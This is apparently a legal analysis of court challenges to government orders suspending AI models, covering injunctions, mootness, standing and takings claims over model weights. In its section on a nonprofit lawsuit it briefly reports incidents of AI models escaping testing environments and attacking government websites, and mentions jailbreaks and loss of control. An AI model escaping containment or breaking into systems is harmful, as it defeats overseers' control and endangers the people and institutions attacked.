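A preliminary injunction blocks an order while the case continues. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar off California to protect whales. The Court lifted the limits the Navy challenged, giving great weight to the Navy's view that realistic training was essential.

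The test for a stay, from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), is nearly the same. The applicant must make a strong showing that it is likely to win. When the government is the opponent, courts consider the public interest together with the harm to the government.

Courts usually don't treat lost money as irreparable harm, because they can award damages later. But the federal government's immunity may prevent a developer from recovering its losses even if it wins, and those losses can then justify pausing the order. The government may reply that the developer could seek compensation for a taking, so a developer that argues too confidently that it will be compensated can weaken its own request for an injunction.

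An order to destroy weights is the easiest to pause, because deletion is permanent and the government loses little by waiting once the model is offline. A suspension is harder to pause, because putting the model back online would expose the public to whatever danger officials have identified. A judge can also grant a very short administrative stay within hours, to allow time to read the filings.

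### The April 2026 refusal to pause the Pentagon's exclusion

Anthropic sought review of the Pentagon's § 4713 exclusion on 9 March 2026 and asked for an emergency stay two days later. The D.C. Circuit denied the stay on 8 April. It called the legal questions difficult and decided on the balance of harms alone, without predicting who would win.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it had documented potentially large losses that it had no way to recover. But they treated nearly all of the harm as financial. They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and that the company had not shown that the dispute was deterring it from speaking. They also quoted Dario Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and noted evidence that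 the publicity had helped the company's consumer app.

On the other side, a stay would have made the military keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted during an active conflict. Claude needed regular updates from Anthropic and contained safeguards that the Pentagon might not want. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology.

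This reasoning is less useful to a government defending a shutdown order. If a court had paused the June order, no agency would have had to buy anything from Anthropic, so the burden that decided the April ruling, prolonged dealings with an unwanted military supplier, would have been missing. It would also have been harder to call the company's losses contained, because every customer had lost the models. The government would have had to show that leaving Fable online was dangerous, and it is unclear whether the jailbreak evidence would have been enough. Judges would still have deferred to some extent on national security.

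The court rejected the stay without deciding whether it had the power to grant one. The government had argued that the review statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1327, gave the court no such power. The court also told both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction over the petition. A shutdown statute should state which court hears challenges and whether that court can pause an order. Otherwise, the parties may spend the first weeks arguing about those questions.

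The court agreed to speed up the case but still took four weeks to rule on the emergency motion. According to the D.C. Circuit docket, the September decision upholding the exclusion came 200 days after the petition. By comparison, the June controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days.

Anthropic did better in San Francisco, where it had also sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as The Volokh Conspiracy noted when the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for a stay. Lin's case covered much broader measures, and 17 days is fast for a contested injunction. If Anthropic had sued over the June order the day it arrived and a judge had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come one day before Commerce lifted the controls.

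### Companies that won early relief

Courts sometimes pause national security measures. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies with military ties, which would have barred Americans from investing in the company. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the measure in March, in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, and Contreras found this evidence far too weak. He also doubted that the listing power was vital to national security, since the government had left it unused for almost 20 years. The Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list.

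TikTok won even faster. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to act against the app, and Commerce then ordered app stores to stop offering it from 27 September. TikTok sued in Washington on 18 September, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the download ban hours before it was due to start. He relied on the Berman Amendment and a similar exception for personal communications.

Users also won in court. A week earlier, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco had blocked a similar order against the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The plaintiffs were American users, many of whom relied on the app to communicate in Chinese, and the judge thought they had raised serious First Amendment questions. In October, three people who earned money from their TikTok videos won an injunction in Pennsylvania against further restrictions on TikTok.

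These plaintiffs had advantages that a developer facing an export order would lack. Both Xiaomi and TikTok could sue under the APA, and TikTok could point to an express statutory exception. The bans on TikTok and WeChat were also due to start on later dates, so judges could keep the apps available while they considered the law. Anthropic's models went offline within hours of the June letter, so a court would have had to order access restored. A delay of even a week before an order takes effect makes early relief much more practical for the company, and officials who know that may be tempted to allow no delay.

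### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic never challenged the June order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company has Canadian software developers who work from Canada and needed Anthropic's models to do their jobs.

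Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and violated the APA. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. The defendants included Howard Lutnick, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Naming an official can matter when the APA does not apply, because the government's general consent to be sued under it may also be unavailable. An older rule from *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949) allows suits against officials who act unconstitutionally or beyond their powers.

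Legion would have had a good argument for standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Legion claimed a contractual right and licence to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and said that each day of the shutdown put its survival at greater risk. The letter directly restricted its Canadian developers' access.

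Courts accept a third party's predictable response as part of the chain of causation, which would have helped Legion if the government had argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American staff. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied to car makers, since the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. Anthropic had switched off its models because of the letter and was trying to restore them, so a ruling against the order would probably have given Legion its access back.

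Having standing to sue does not give a party the right to a hearing. Under *O'Bannon*, the nursing-home case, Legion would have struggled to argue that officials should have consulted it before acting against Anthropic. It could still have argued that the order was unlawful, although § 4821 would have blocked its APA claim. Its IEEPA argument had a different problem because the two provisions Lutnick cited come from export-control law.

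Anthropic restored access on 1 July, eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before a judge decided any of these issues. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

### Whether withdrawing the order ends the case

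Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot if the government withdraws its order and the plaintiff has nothing left to gain from a ruling. Officials could otherwise escape review by withdrawing an order before judgment and reissuing it later, so courts recognise an exception for voluntary cessation. Under this exception, a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume.

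In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had put Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, on the No Fly List. It removed him while his lawsuit was pending, and an official declared that he would not be put back on the list based on the information then available. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue because the declaration did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

If Legion had persisted, it could have made much the same argument about the June order. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed one jailbreak, without conceding that it lacked the power to impose them. The head of its export bureau later reminded developers that the department still had tools to restrict their models. Legion could also have relied on the exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for courts to resolve, and eighteen days would easily be short enough.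 But it is harder to prove that another order would harm the same customer than that some developer will receive one, so Anthropic would be a better plaintiff on this point.

Some precedents on mootness also favour the government. In 2020 a group of plaintiffs sued over West Virginia's Covid-19 restrictions, and the governor later ended them. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice* (Harris, 2022), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, found the case moot because there was no reasonable chance that the orders would return. A permanent rule change can also make a case moot. Schwabe's *Court Dismisses Mid-America as Moot Following DOT's Interim Final Rule* describes a challenge to race- and sex-based presumptions in a federal transport programme. The court dismissed it after the department removed the presumptions, although the plaintiffs and the government had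 both argued that the case should continue. Commerce would have a stronger mootness argument if it adopted a rule that customers' remote use of a model is not an export than if it only lifted one licence requirement, which would leave its claimed power intact.

### Relief for one customer or for everyone

Even if a customer had won an injunction, it might not have restored the models for anyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not parties to the case. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiff complete relief.

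Under that rule, a judge could have barred Commerce from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion and left the order in place for all other customers. Anthropic could have complied easily, since it knew which account was Legion's. If Anthropic had sued instead, complete relief would have meant freeing it to serve all its customers. *CASA* therefore makes the developer's decision whether to sue much more important. Customers who do not want to depend on the developer could bring a class action, but they would need to persuade a judge to certify the class, which takes time in an emergency.

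The Court left open whether judges may still vacate an agency's action for everyone under the APA. Legion requested that remedy, but the exemption in § 4821 would have been an obstacle. If an order is issued under a statute without such an exemption, a single customer might still be able to have the entire order vacated.

### Asking a court to order the halt

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. No agency had ordered such a halt. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

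Their main claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- trying to build AI as broadly capable as people, or superintelligence
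- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance. They support their case by citing incidents in which models escaped testing environments and attacked government websites, and warnings from the companies' leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

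The claim about hacking looks the most conventional, because breaking into computers is already illegal. The plaintiffs would still have to connect a model's actions to its developer's legal duties. They would find it much harder to identify an existing law that forbids building superintelligence. California judges can also decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to set complex economic policy, and the companies will surely argue that a freeze on frontier AI is a decision for the legislature.

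Standing may be less of an obstacle than it would be in federal court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing merely by spending money to oppose a policy. The California Supreme Court was more generous in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where it held that staff time an association had diverted in response to an insurer's practices counted as a loss under the Unfair Competition Law.

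State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge may find such conditions easier to justify than a complete freeze, but someone would have to decide whether a model met them, and the court could end up running something like a licensing scheme. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This weakens the case for an emergency order but does not necessarily make the dispute moot.

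A court-ordered halt gives a company most of the hearing that Anthropic lacked in June. The plaintiffs must present their evidence, the company can answer it, and a judge who did not bring the case decides whether they have proved enough. In an emergency, a California judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice, but must normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. Private plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction must also usually provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves to have been wrongly granted. For a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers, the security could far exceed what four nonprofits can raise.

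That procedure would remove most of a company's due process claim. The company could still object on free-speech grounds, since judges also issued the orders in *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case.

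## Who can claim payment, for what property and in which court

A developer can seek compensation from the government for a taking if it cannot get a shutdown order lifted, or gets it lifted only after weeks of lost business. To succeed, it must own property that the Takings Clause protects and sue in the right court.

### Weights as a trade secret

A developer's best argument that its weights are property is that they are a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data in order to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to rely on the data when competitors applied, and to publish some of it. The outcome depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch:

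- Until October 1972 the statute did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably count on it.
- From then until September 1978 the statute guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that guarantee, it could owe compensation.
- After that, the law told companies how the EPA could use and publish their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms by registering its pesticides, so it had no claim.

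The Court added that an owner loses its property in a trade secret once others learn the secret or are allowed to use it. A government that made a developer give its weights to a rival could therefore take property even if it never published them.

Model weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers easily qualify as a trade secret. But trade secret law generally lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and Musser notes that distillation can recreate a model's behaviour for far less than the original cost. A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but has no property right to stop a competitor from independently building an equally good model.

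Under *Monsanto*, the date of a shutdown statute also matters. If a law lets officials inspect weights as a condition of operating a model, a company that trains a model after it passes will find it harder to argue that it expected them to stay secret. Musser therefore suggests that regulators avoid promising secrecy. Some scholars object that the government cannot make a company give up property in exchange for a licence.

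The Supreme Court gave that objection some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. It compared this to the bargain in *Monsanto*, but the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit, observing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Officials would say that a model capable of breaking into hospital computers is much more like a pesticide. The developer would have the stronger argument if the model were harmless.

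### Copyright, patents and servers

Copyright adds little, because weights have no human author. The code that trains and runs a model may qualify, and so may patents on particular techniques, but it is uncertain whether the Takings Clause covers patents. As Musser explains, the Federal Circuit ruled in 2006 that a patent owner could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed its patent, and in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises". The Court added that it was not deciding whether patents are property under the Takings Clause.

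Even a clear answer would rarely help a company facing a shutdown. A patent or copyright mainly lets its owner stop other people from using the invention or work, and the owner can still do that while its model is offline. If the government itself uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 without proving a taking.

Servers and chips are property, and the government would normally have to pay for them if it seized them for its own use. An order that only stops one model leaves the owner free to run others on the same machines. In *Conti v. United States* (2002), a fisherman sought compensation for his boat and nets after the government banned drift gillnets in the Atlantic swordfish fishery. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because he still had the equipment and could use it elsewhere or sell it. The owner of a rack of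 AI chips would usually have even more alternatives.

### xAI's claim against California

The trade secret theory is now before the Ninth Circuit in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and the next day posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. xAI argued that the law demanded more detail and that publishing it would destroy valuable secrets about how the company chooses and prepares its data.

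Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to block the law. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not identified anything distinctive about its own data. It had also acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives an example of what xAI still had to show. A company might have a secret and very efficient way to filter data, but it could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the method.

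A dispute about weights would not have this weakness, because a developer can point to a particular file, show who has access to it and explain what a rival would gain from a copy. xAI's other difficulties are more relevant. Hattingh doubts that courts will treat the law as an outright taking, partly because California would extinguish the secret rather than acquire it. An order to delete weights would also extinguish a secret without the government acquiring it.

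xAI has an answer in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A company building boats for the Navy defaulted, and the government took the unfinished hulls. Its suppliers had liens on them (legal claims that secured their unpaid bills), which they could not enforce against the government. The Supreme Court ordered compensation because the suppliers had property before the government acted and none afterwards. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a secret that the government forces into the open.

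xAI filed that brief in another case, about an Oregon law on drug prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug makers' takings claim, reasoning that companies in a "highly regulated" industry could not reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI objected that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation, yet Monsanto partly won. It had a direct interest, because California had used the same argument against it. The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) stresses that the state may release trade secrets only when this is in the public interest, and questions whether the whole law can be invalid when *Monsanto* itself allowed some disclosure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

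The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The judges may say little about property, since the debate over the appeal has mostly been about free speech. Their ruling would also not bind the Federal Circuit, which decides nearly all appeals about takings by the federal government. Still, if the "highly regulated" argument spreads, each new AI law will make it harder for developers to claim that they expected to keep their secrets.

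### Why lost contracts usually go unpaid

A shutdown harms many companies that do not own the model, most of which lose a contract. During the First World War, Omnia Commercial had the right to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire plate production for 1918 and told it not to fulfil Omnia's contract.

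In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that Omnia's contract for steel was property and that Omnia had lost its expected profit. But the government had taken the steel, not the contract, which had only become impossible to perform. The Court called frustration and appropriation "essentially different things" and denied compensation.

The Federal Circuit followed *Omnia* in *Huntleigh USA v. United States* (2008). After the September 2001 attacks, Congress moved airport screening from private companies to a new federal agency. Huntleigh lost its screening contracts with airlines, but the government owed it nothing for them because the agency had not taken them over. A developer would face the same problem if a shutdown order ended its customer contracts, even if it could recover something for the weights.

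The rule has limits. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), the government requisitioned a power company's electricity, which meant using water that a paper mill had a right to draw. The mill won because the government had in effect taken the water itself. If officials took over a computing cluster that a developer had leased for its exclusive use, the developer could make a similar claim.

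A company can also try to show that officials targeted its contract. During the 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, the government allegedly insisted that the carmakers drop some of their dealers. The Federal Circuit held in *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) that *Omnia* did not automatically defeat the dealers' claims. The dealers lost years later because they could not prove that their franchises would have been worth anything without the rescue.

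### Hosts, investors and customers

A cloud host that loses computing fees because a developer must stop running its model is in much the same position as Omnia. It still has its servers and can rent them to someone else. Its claim would be much stronger if officials seized the servers or occupied them for their own purposes.

Shareholders normally cannot sue over an order that reduces the value of their shares, because the claim belongs to the company and any compensation should benefit them through it. Starr International, a large shareholder in the insurer AIG, sued over the terms on which the government acquired most of the company in the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Circuit held in 2017 that only AIG could have brought the claim. A lender may have a stronger claim than a shareholder if the developer pledged its servers or trade secrets as security for a loan. Under *Armstrong*,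 destroying the lender's lien could be a taking of the lender's property, but a suspension would normally leave the lien in place.

Customers usually have a licence to use the model, and its terms commonly let the provider suspend access to comply with the law. *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946) suggests that such a right may be worth little. The government took over a building, and one tenant's lease provided that it would end if this happened. The Supreme Court said this tenant had no right that outlasted the taking, so the government owed it nothing for the remaining term.

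If a provider must give 30 days' notice before ending a licence, the customer arguably has a property interest lasting 30 days. Its value would be what access is worth minus the price the customer has agreed to pay. That difference may be close to zero when a competitor offers a similar model at a similar price. Both *Omnia* and the wording of Legion LegalTech's contract would have been obstacles to its claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5.

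Customers with their own copies of a model are better placed to claim payment. For example, a hospital group might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its records and keep the new weights secret. If the original licence allows this, the new weights are the group's trade secret, and an order to erase them directly affects its property. A business that fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers may own only the training examples it supplied, depending on the contract.

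### The Court of Federal Claims

District courts can hear Tucker Act claims only up to $10,000, so a claim over a commercial AI model would almost certainly go to the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. The export-control law's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act should not prevent such a claim, so Anthropic could still seek compensation for the June 2026 order.

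A district court granted Monsanto an injunction, but the Supreme Court set it aside because the company could seek payment under the Tucker Act after the EPA had used its data, and the Constitution does not require payment in advance. The Court presumes that the Tucker Act remains available unless Congress clearly withdraws it, so an owner could still bring a claim under the Act if a shutdown statute had no provision on payment.

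Owners have six years to sue, usually starting once the taking has happened and they know or should know about it. For the June order, they would have until June 2032. In *John R. Sand & Gravel v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce this limit even if the government doesn't raise it.

A more immediate obstacle is 28 U.S.C. § 1500, which bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the same owner has another suit pending against the government over substantially the same facts. The bar applies even if one suit seeks an injunction and the other seeks money. The Tohono O'odham Nation, a Native American tribe in Arizona, sued in a district court over the government's management of its assets and filed in the Court of Federal Claims the next day. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Court of Federal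 Claims could not hear the tribe's claim.

A developer that sues first in a district court to save its model must therefore normally finish that case, including any appeal, before it sues for compensation. The six-year time limit for the compensation claim keeps running in the meantime. The Federal Circuit allows both suits if the developer files in the Court of Federal Claims first, under an old precedent that the Supreme Court has not reviewed. But asking for money first makes it easier for the government to argue that an injunction is unnecessary.

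### Orders by towns and states

*Knick* allowed owners to bring takings claims against towns and counties in federal court, but it helped much less with claims against states. 42 U.S.C. § 1983 lets people sue local governments for constitutional violations, but not states, and several federal appeals courts have held since *Knick* that states remain immune from takings claims for money in federal court.

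An owner seeking payment from a state usually has to sue in state court. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), farmers claimed that a highway barrier had flooded their land. The Supreme Court did not decide whether they could sue directly under the Takings Clause, because Texas law already gave them a way to seek compensation. California's constitution also requires payment when the state takes or damages property for public use. xAI is trying to stop California's AB 2013 rather than obtain payment for it, so the state could argue that the company should first seek compensation in state court. Musser advises legislators to include a compensation procedure, such as the arbitration that the Court accepted in *Monsanto*, so that their laws are not struck down as the Massachusetts tobacco law was.

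### Payment for an order that was illegal

Compensation is harder to obtain if the official had no power to issue the order. Traditionally, the government pays only for takings it has authorised, because an official who acts without authority does not act for the government. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal commission used more of a rented building than Congress had agreed to pay for, and the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation for the extra space. The rule also helped the steel companies obtain their injunction in *Youngstown*, because the Court doubted that they could recover money later for an unlawful seizure.

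The owner of an AI system that the government shuts down is unlikely to recover damages under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because the Act excludes claims over discretionary policy decisions, even when an official abuses that discretion. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to regulators who had become closely involved in running a Texas savings institution, because their choices served regulatory policy. The exclusion would almost certainly also cover a decision to halt a model that looks dangerous.

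The exclusion does not protect an official who ignores a specific duty. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that an agency had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the suit continue because the agency had no discretion to skip that step. A developer could use the case if officials deleted weights that a statute required them to preserve. But the Act also bars claims for interference with contracts and protects employees who carefully carry out a regulation that later proves invalid.

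A developer could thus win its challenge to an illegal order and still recover nothing for the weeks its model was offline. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024) made that outcome less likely. Darby and 37 other landlords and property owners sought compensation for the pandemic eviction ban, which the Supreme Court ended in *Alabama Association of Realtors*. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in May 2022, reasoning that an order without legal authority could not be a taking.

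The Federal Circuit revived the case. It distinguished officials who act entirely outside their job from those who make a legal mistake while doing it. The eviction ban was "authorized" for a takings claim, even though it was unlawful, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been trying in good faith to carry out a public health statute and issuing orders to control disease was part of its normal work. The landlords could also argue that the government had physically taken their property by forcing them to keep tenants who had not paid.

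The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Darby* on 6 June 2025. Inverse Condemnation's *Here's the latest in a case we've been following* quotes a dissent arguing that the Supreme Court "has consistently held" that unauthorised acts cannot make the government liable for a taking. The government got more time to seek Supreme Court review but gave up in November, according to Poist (2025) in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, and the case moved on to what the landlords should recover. *Darby* therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims, though the Supreme Court could still reject its reasoning in a later case.

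Under *Darby*, Anthropic could probably meet the authorisation requirement for the June 2026 order even if remote use of a model is not an export. Restricting sensitive technology is part of the Commerce Department's normal work, and no statute expressly forbade it to control remote access. This would change if officials broke an explicit prohibition, for example by deleting weights that Congress had told them to preserve. *Darby* is less helpful on whether a suspension takes anything, because the landlords had unwanted tenants in their buildings, while a developer whose model is switched off still has sole possession of the weights.

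## When a suspension or ban requires payment

Governments often restrict the use of property, usually without paying compensation. A developer that owns its weights and has sued in the right court must also show that the shutdown order burdened it heavily enough to be a taking. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court said that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far". The Court has since adopted a fixed rule for owners who lose all economically beneficial use of their property and a balancing test for most others.

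### Losing all of the property's value

In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later, to protect the coast, the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that deprives land of all economically beneficial use is a taking, however good the reason for it. The state can avoid paying only if its property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

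A developer would want to use this rule because it leaves little room to argue about how dangerous the model was. But it may apply only to land. The *Lucas* majority wrote that owners of personal property (anything other than land and buildings) should realise that new regulation might make it worthless, since states have always controlled commerce closely. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Court gave personal property the same protection as land against physical seizure but kept the distinction between them for regulation.

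Lower-court judges have disagreed about which takings test applies to trade secrets. In the Massachusetts tobacco case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, two judges agreed that forcing companies to publish their formulas was a taking, but for different reasons. Musser explains that one judge thought publication destroyed the whole property right. The other thought the rule about total destruction covered only land, and found a taking under the balancing test instead.

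Even if *Lucas* applies to model weights, few shutdown orders would destroy all their value. A developer that cannot sell access to a model may still be able to use it to write code or to help train a successor. The *Lucas* majority accepted that an owner who loses 95% of the value falls outside the rule and might receive no compensation.

If an order forbade every use, the government could invoke the exception for uses that were already illegal, but it would have to find a law that the developer was breaking by running the model. Computer crime laws forbid breaking into a hospital's network, but they do not obviously forbid offering a model that mostly drafts emails and that a few customers misuse.

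### The three *Penn Central* factors

Most claims over a suspension or ban would depend on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of the station. The city had made the station a protected landmark and refused permission, which cost the owner millions of dollars a year in rent. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

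1. the economic impact on the owner
2. how far the restriction interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when it invested
3. the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembled a physical seizure or was part of a general programme for the public good.

The owner lost 6–3 because it could keep running the station as it had for 65 years, earn a reasonable return, and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

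The Court gave the factors no fixed weights, so outcomes are hard to predict. An essay from the Civitas Institute, a think tank, criticizes the test as a "mysterious formula" and as unfair to owners. In March 2026 the Supreme Court turned down a water-rights case in which a legal group had urged it to overhaul the law on regulatory takings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026). *Penn Central* therefore remains the test. But Wolf's *Cornerstones and Keystones* (2026) argues that the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts has been weakening older takings precedents without openly overruling them. A developer might therefore get a more sympathetic hearing from the Court than the older cases suggest.

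### One model or the developer's full range

To measure economic impact, a court compares what the owner lost with what it had before. If officials ban one of a developer's five models, the developer will say that it lost an entire product, while the government will say that the developer lost only part of its product range.

In *Penn Central*, the Court refused to treat the airspace above the station as a separate property. Deciding what counted as a single property was harder in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). The Murr family owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one to pay for work on the cabin on the other. Rules protecting the river prevented them from selling or building on the lots separately, because each had too little land suitable for development.

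The Murrs said the rules had taken nearly all the value of the lot they wanted to sell. The Court ruled 5–3 that the two lots counted as one property. The majority asked whether a reasonable owner would expect the law to treat the lots as one property or two, considering how the law divided the land, its physical characteristics, and whether the restricted lot added value to the other. An appraisal valued the lots at $698,300 together under the rules and $771,000 as two separate building sites, a difference of less than 10%.

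For AI models, the first two considerations mostly favour treating each model as separate property. A developer stores each model's weights in separate files and often sets a separate price for using it. Two versions of the same underlying model, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would be harder to separate. The third consideration helps the government, because some customers who lose one model will move to another from the same developer. A court could sensibly treat the banned model as the whole property but subtract from the developer's loss any income that moved to its other models.

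### Temporary restrictions

An owner could also make a loss look larger by counting only the period of the restriction. Between 1981 and 1984, a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months while it worked out how to keep the lake clear. The landowners argued that *Lucas* entitled them to payment because they had lost all use of their land for those months.

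In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected, 6–3, the argument that a temporary ban on building is automatically a taking. The majority reasoned that property includes its future use, and that the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It also worried that officials who had to pay for every pause would rush their decisions. A temporary ban can still be a taking under *Penn Central*, and the Court said that a building ban lasting more than a year may deserve special scepticism. But the landowners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal.

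*First English*, the flooded campground case, is consistent with this because the Court did not decide whether the temporary ban was a taking. A California appeals court ruled in 1989 that it was not, so the church received no compensation.

The reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* suits land better than AI models. The trial court found that people around the lake typically held a lot for 25 years before building on it. A leading AI model may sell well for only a year or so before a better one replaces it. A 32-month suspension could therefore outlast the model's commercial life, and the model would not regain its value when the suspension ended. A developer should use sales figures for its earlier models to prove this short commercial life, since a judge used to land cases may not assume it.

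### Gold mines, eagle feathers, turkeys and eggs

The closest Supreme Court case involved a wartime shutdown of the gold mining industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating within 60 days because copper mines urgently needed workers and machinery. The Board lifted the order in June 1945. The owners kept their mines and could maintain them, and the smallest mines could stay open.

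Six owners won compensation in a lower court, and the government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the owners because the Board had never occupied or used the mines and had a reasonable wartime purpose. Few gold miners had actually moved to the other mines. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the order had much the same effect on the owners as a temporary seizure.

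The government would rely heavily on *Central Eureka*, in which the Court held that officials did not have to pay for closing gold mines for more than two years, even though the mines were not dangerous. By comparison, a suspension of a few weeks to stop hacking looks easy to defend. But the Court emphasised the needs of a country at war, so a peacetime order would have less support.

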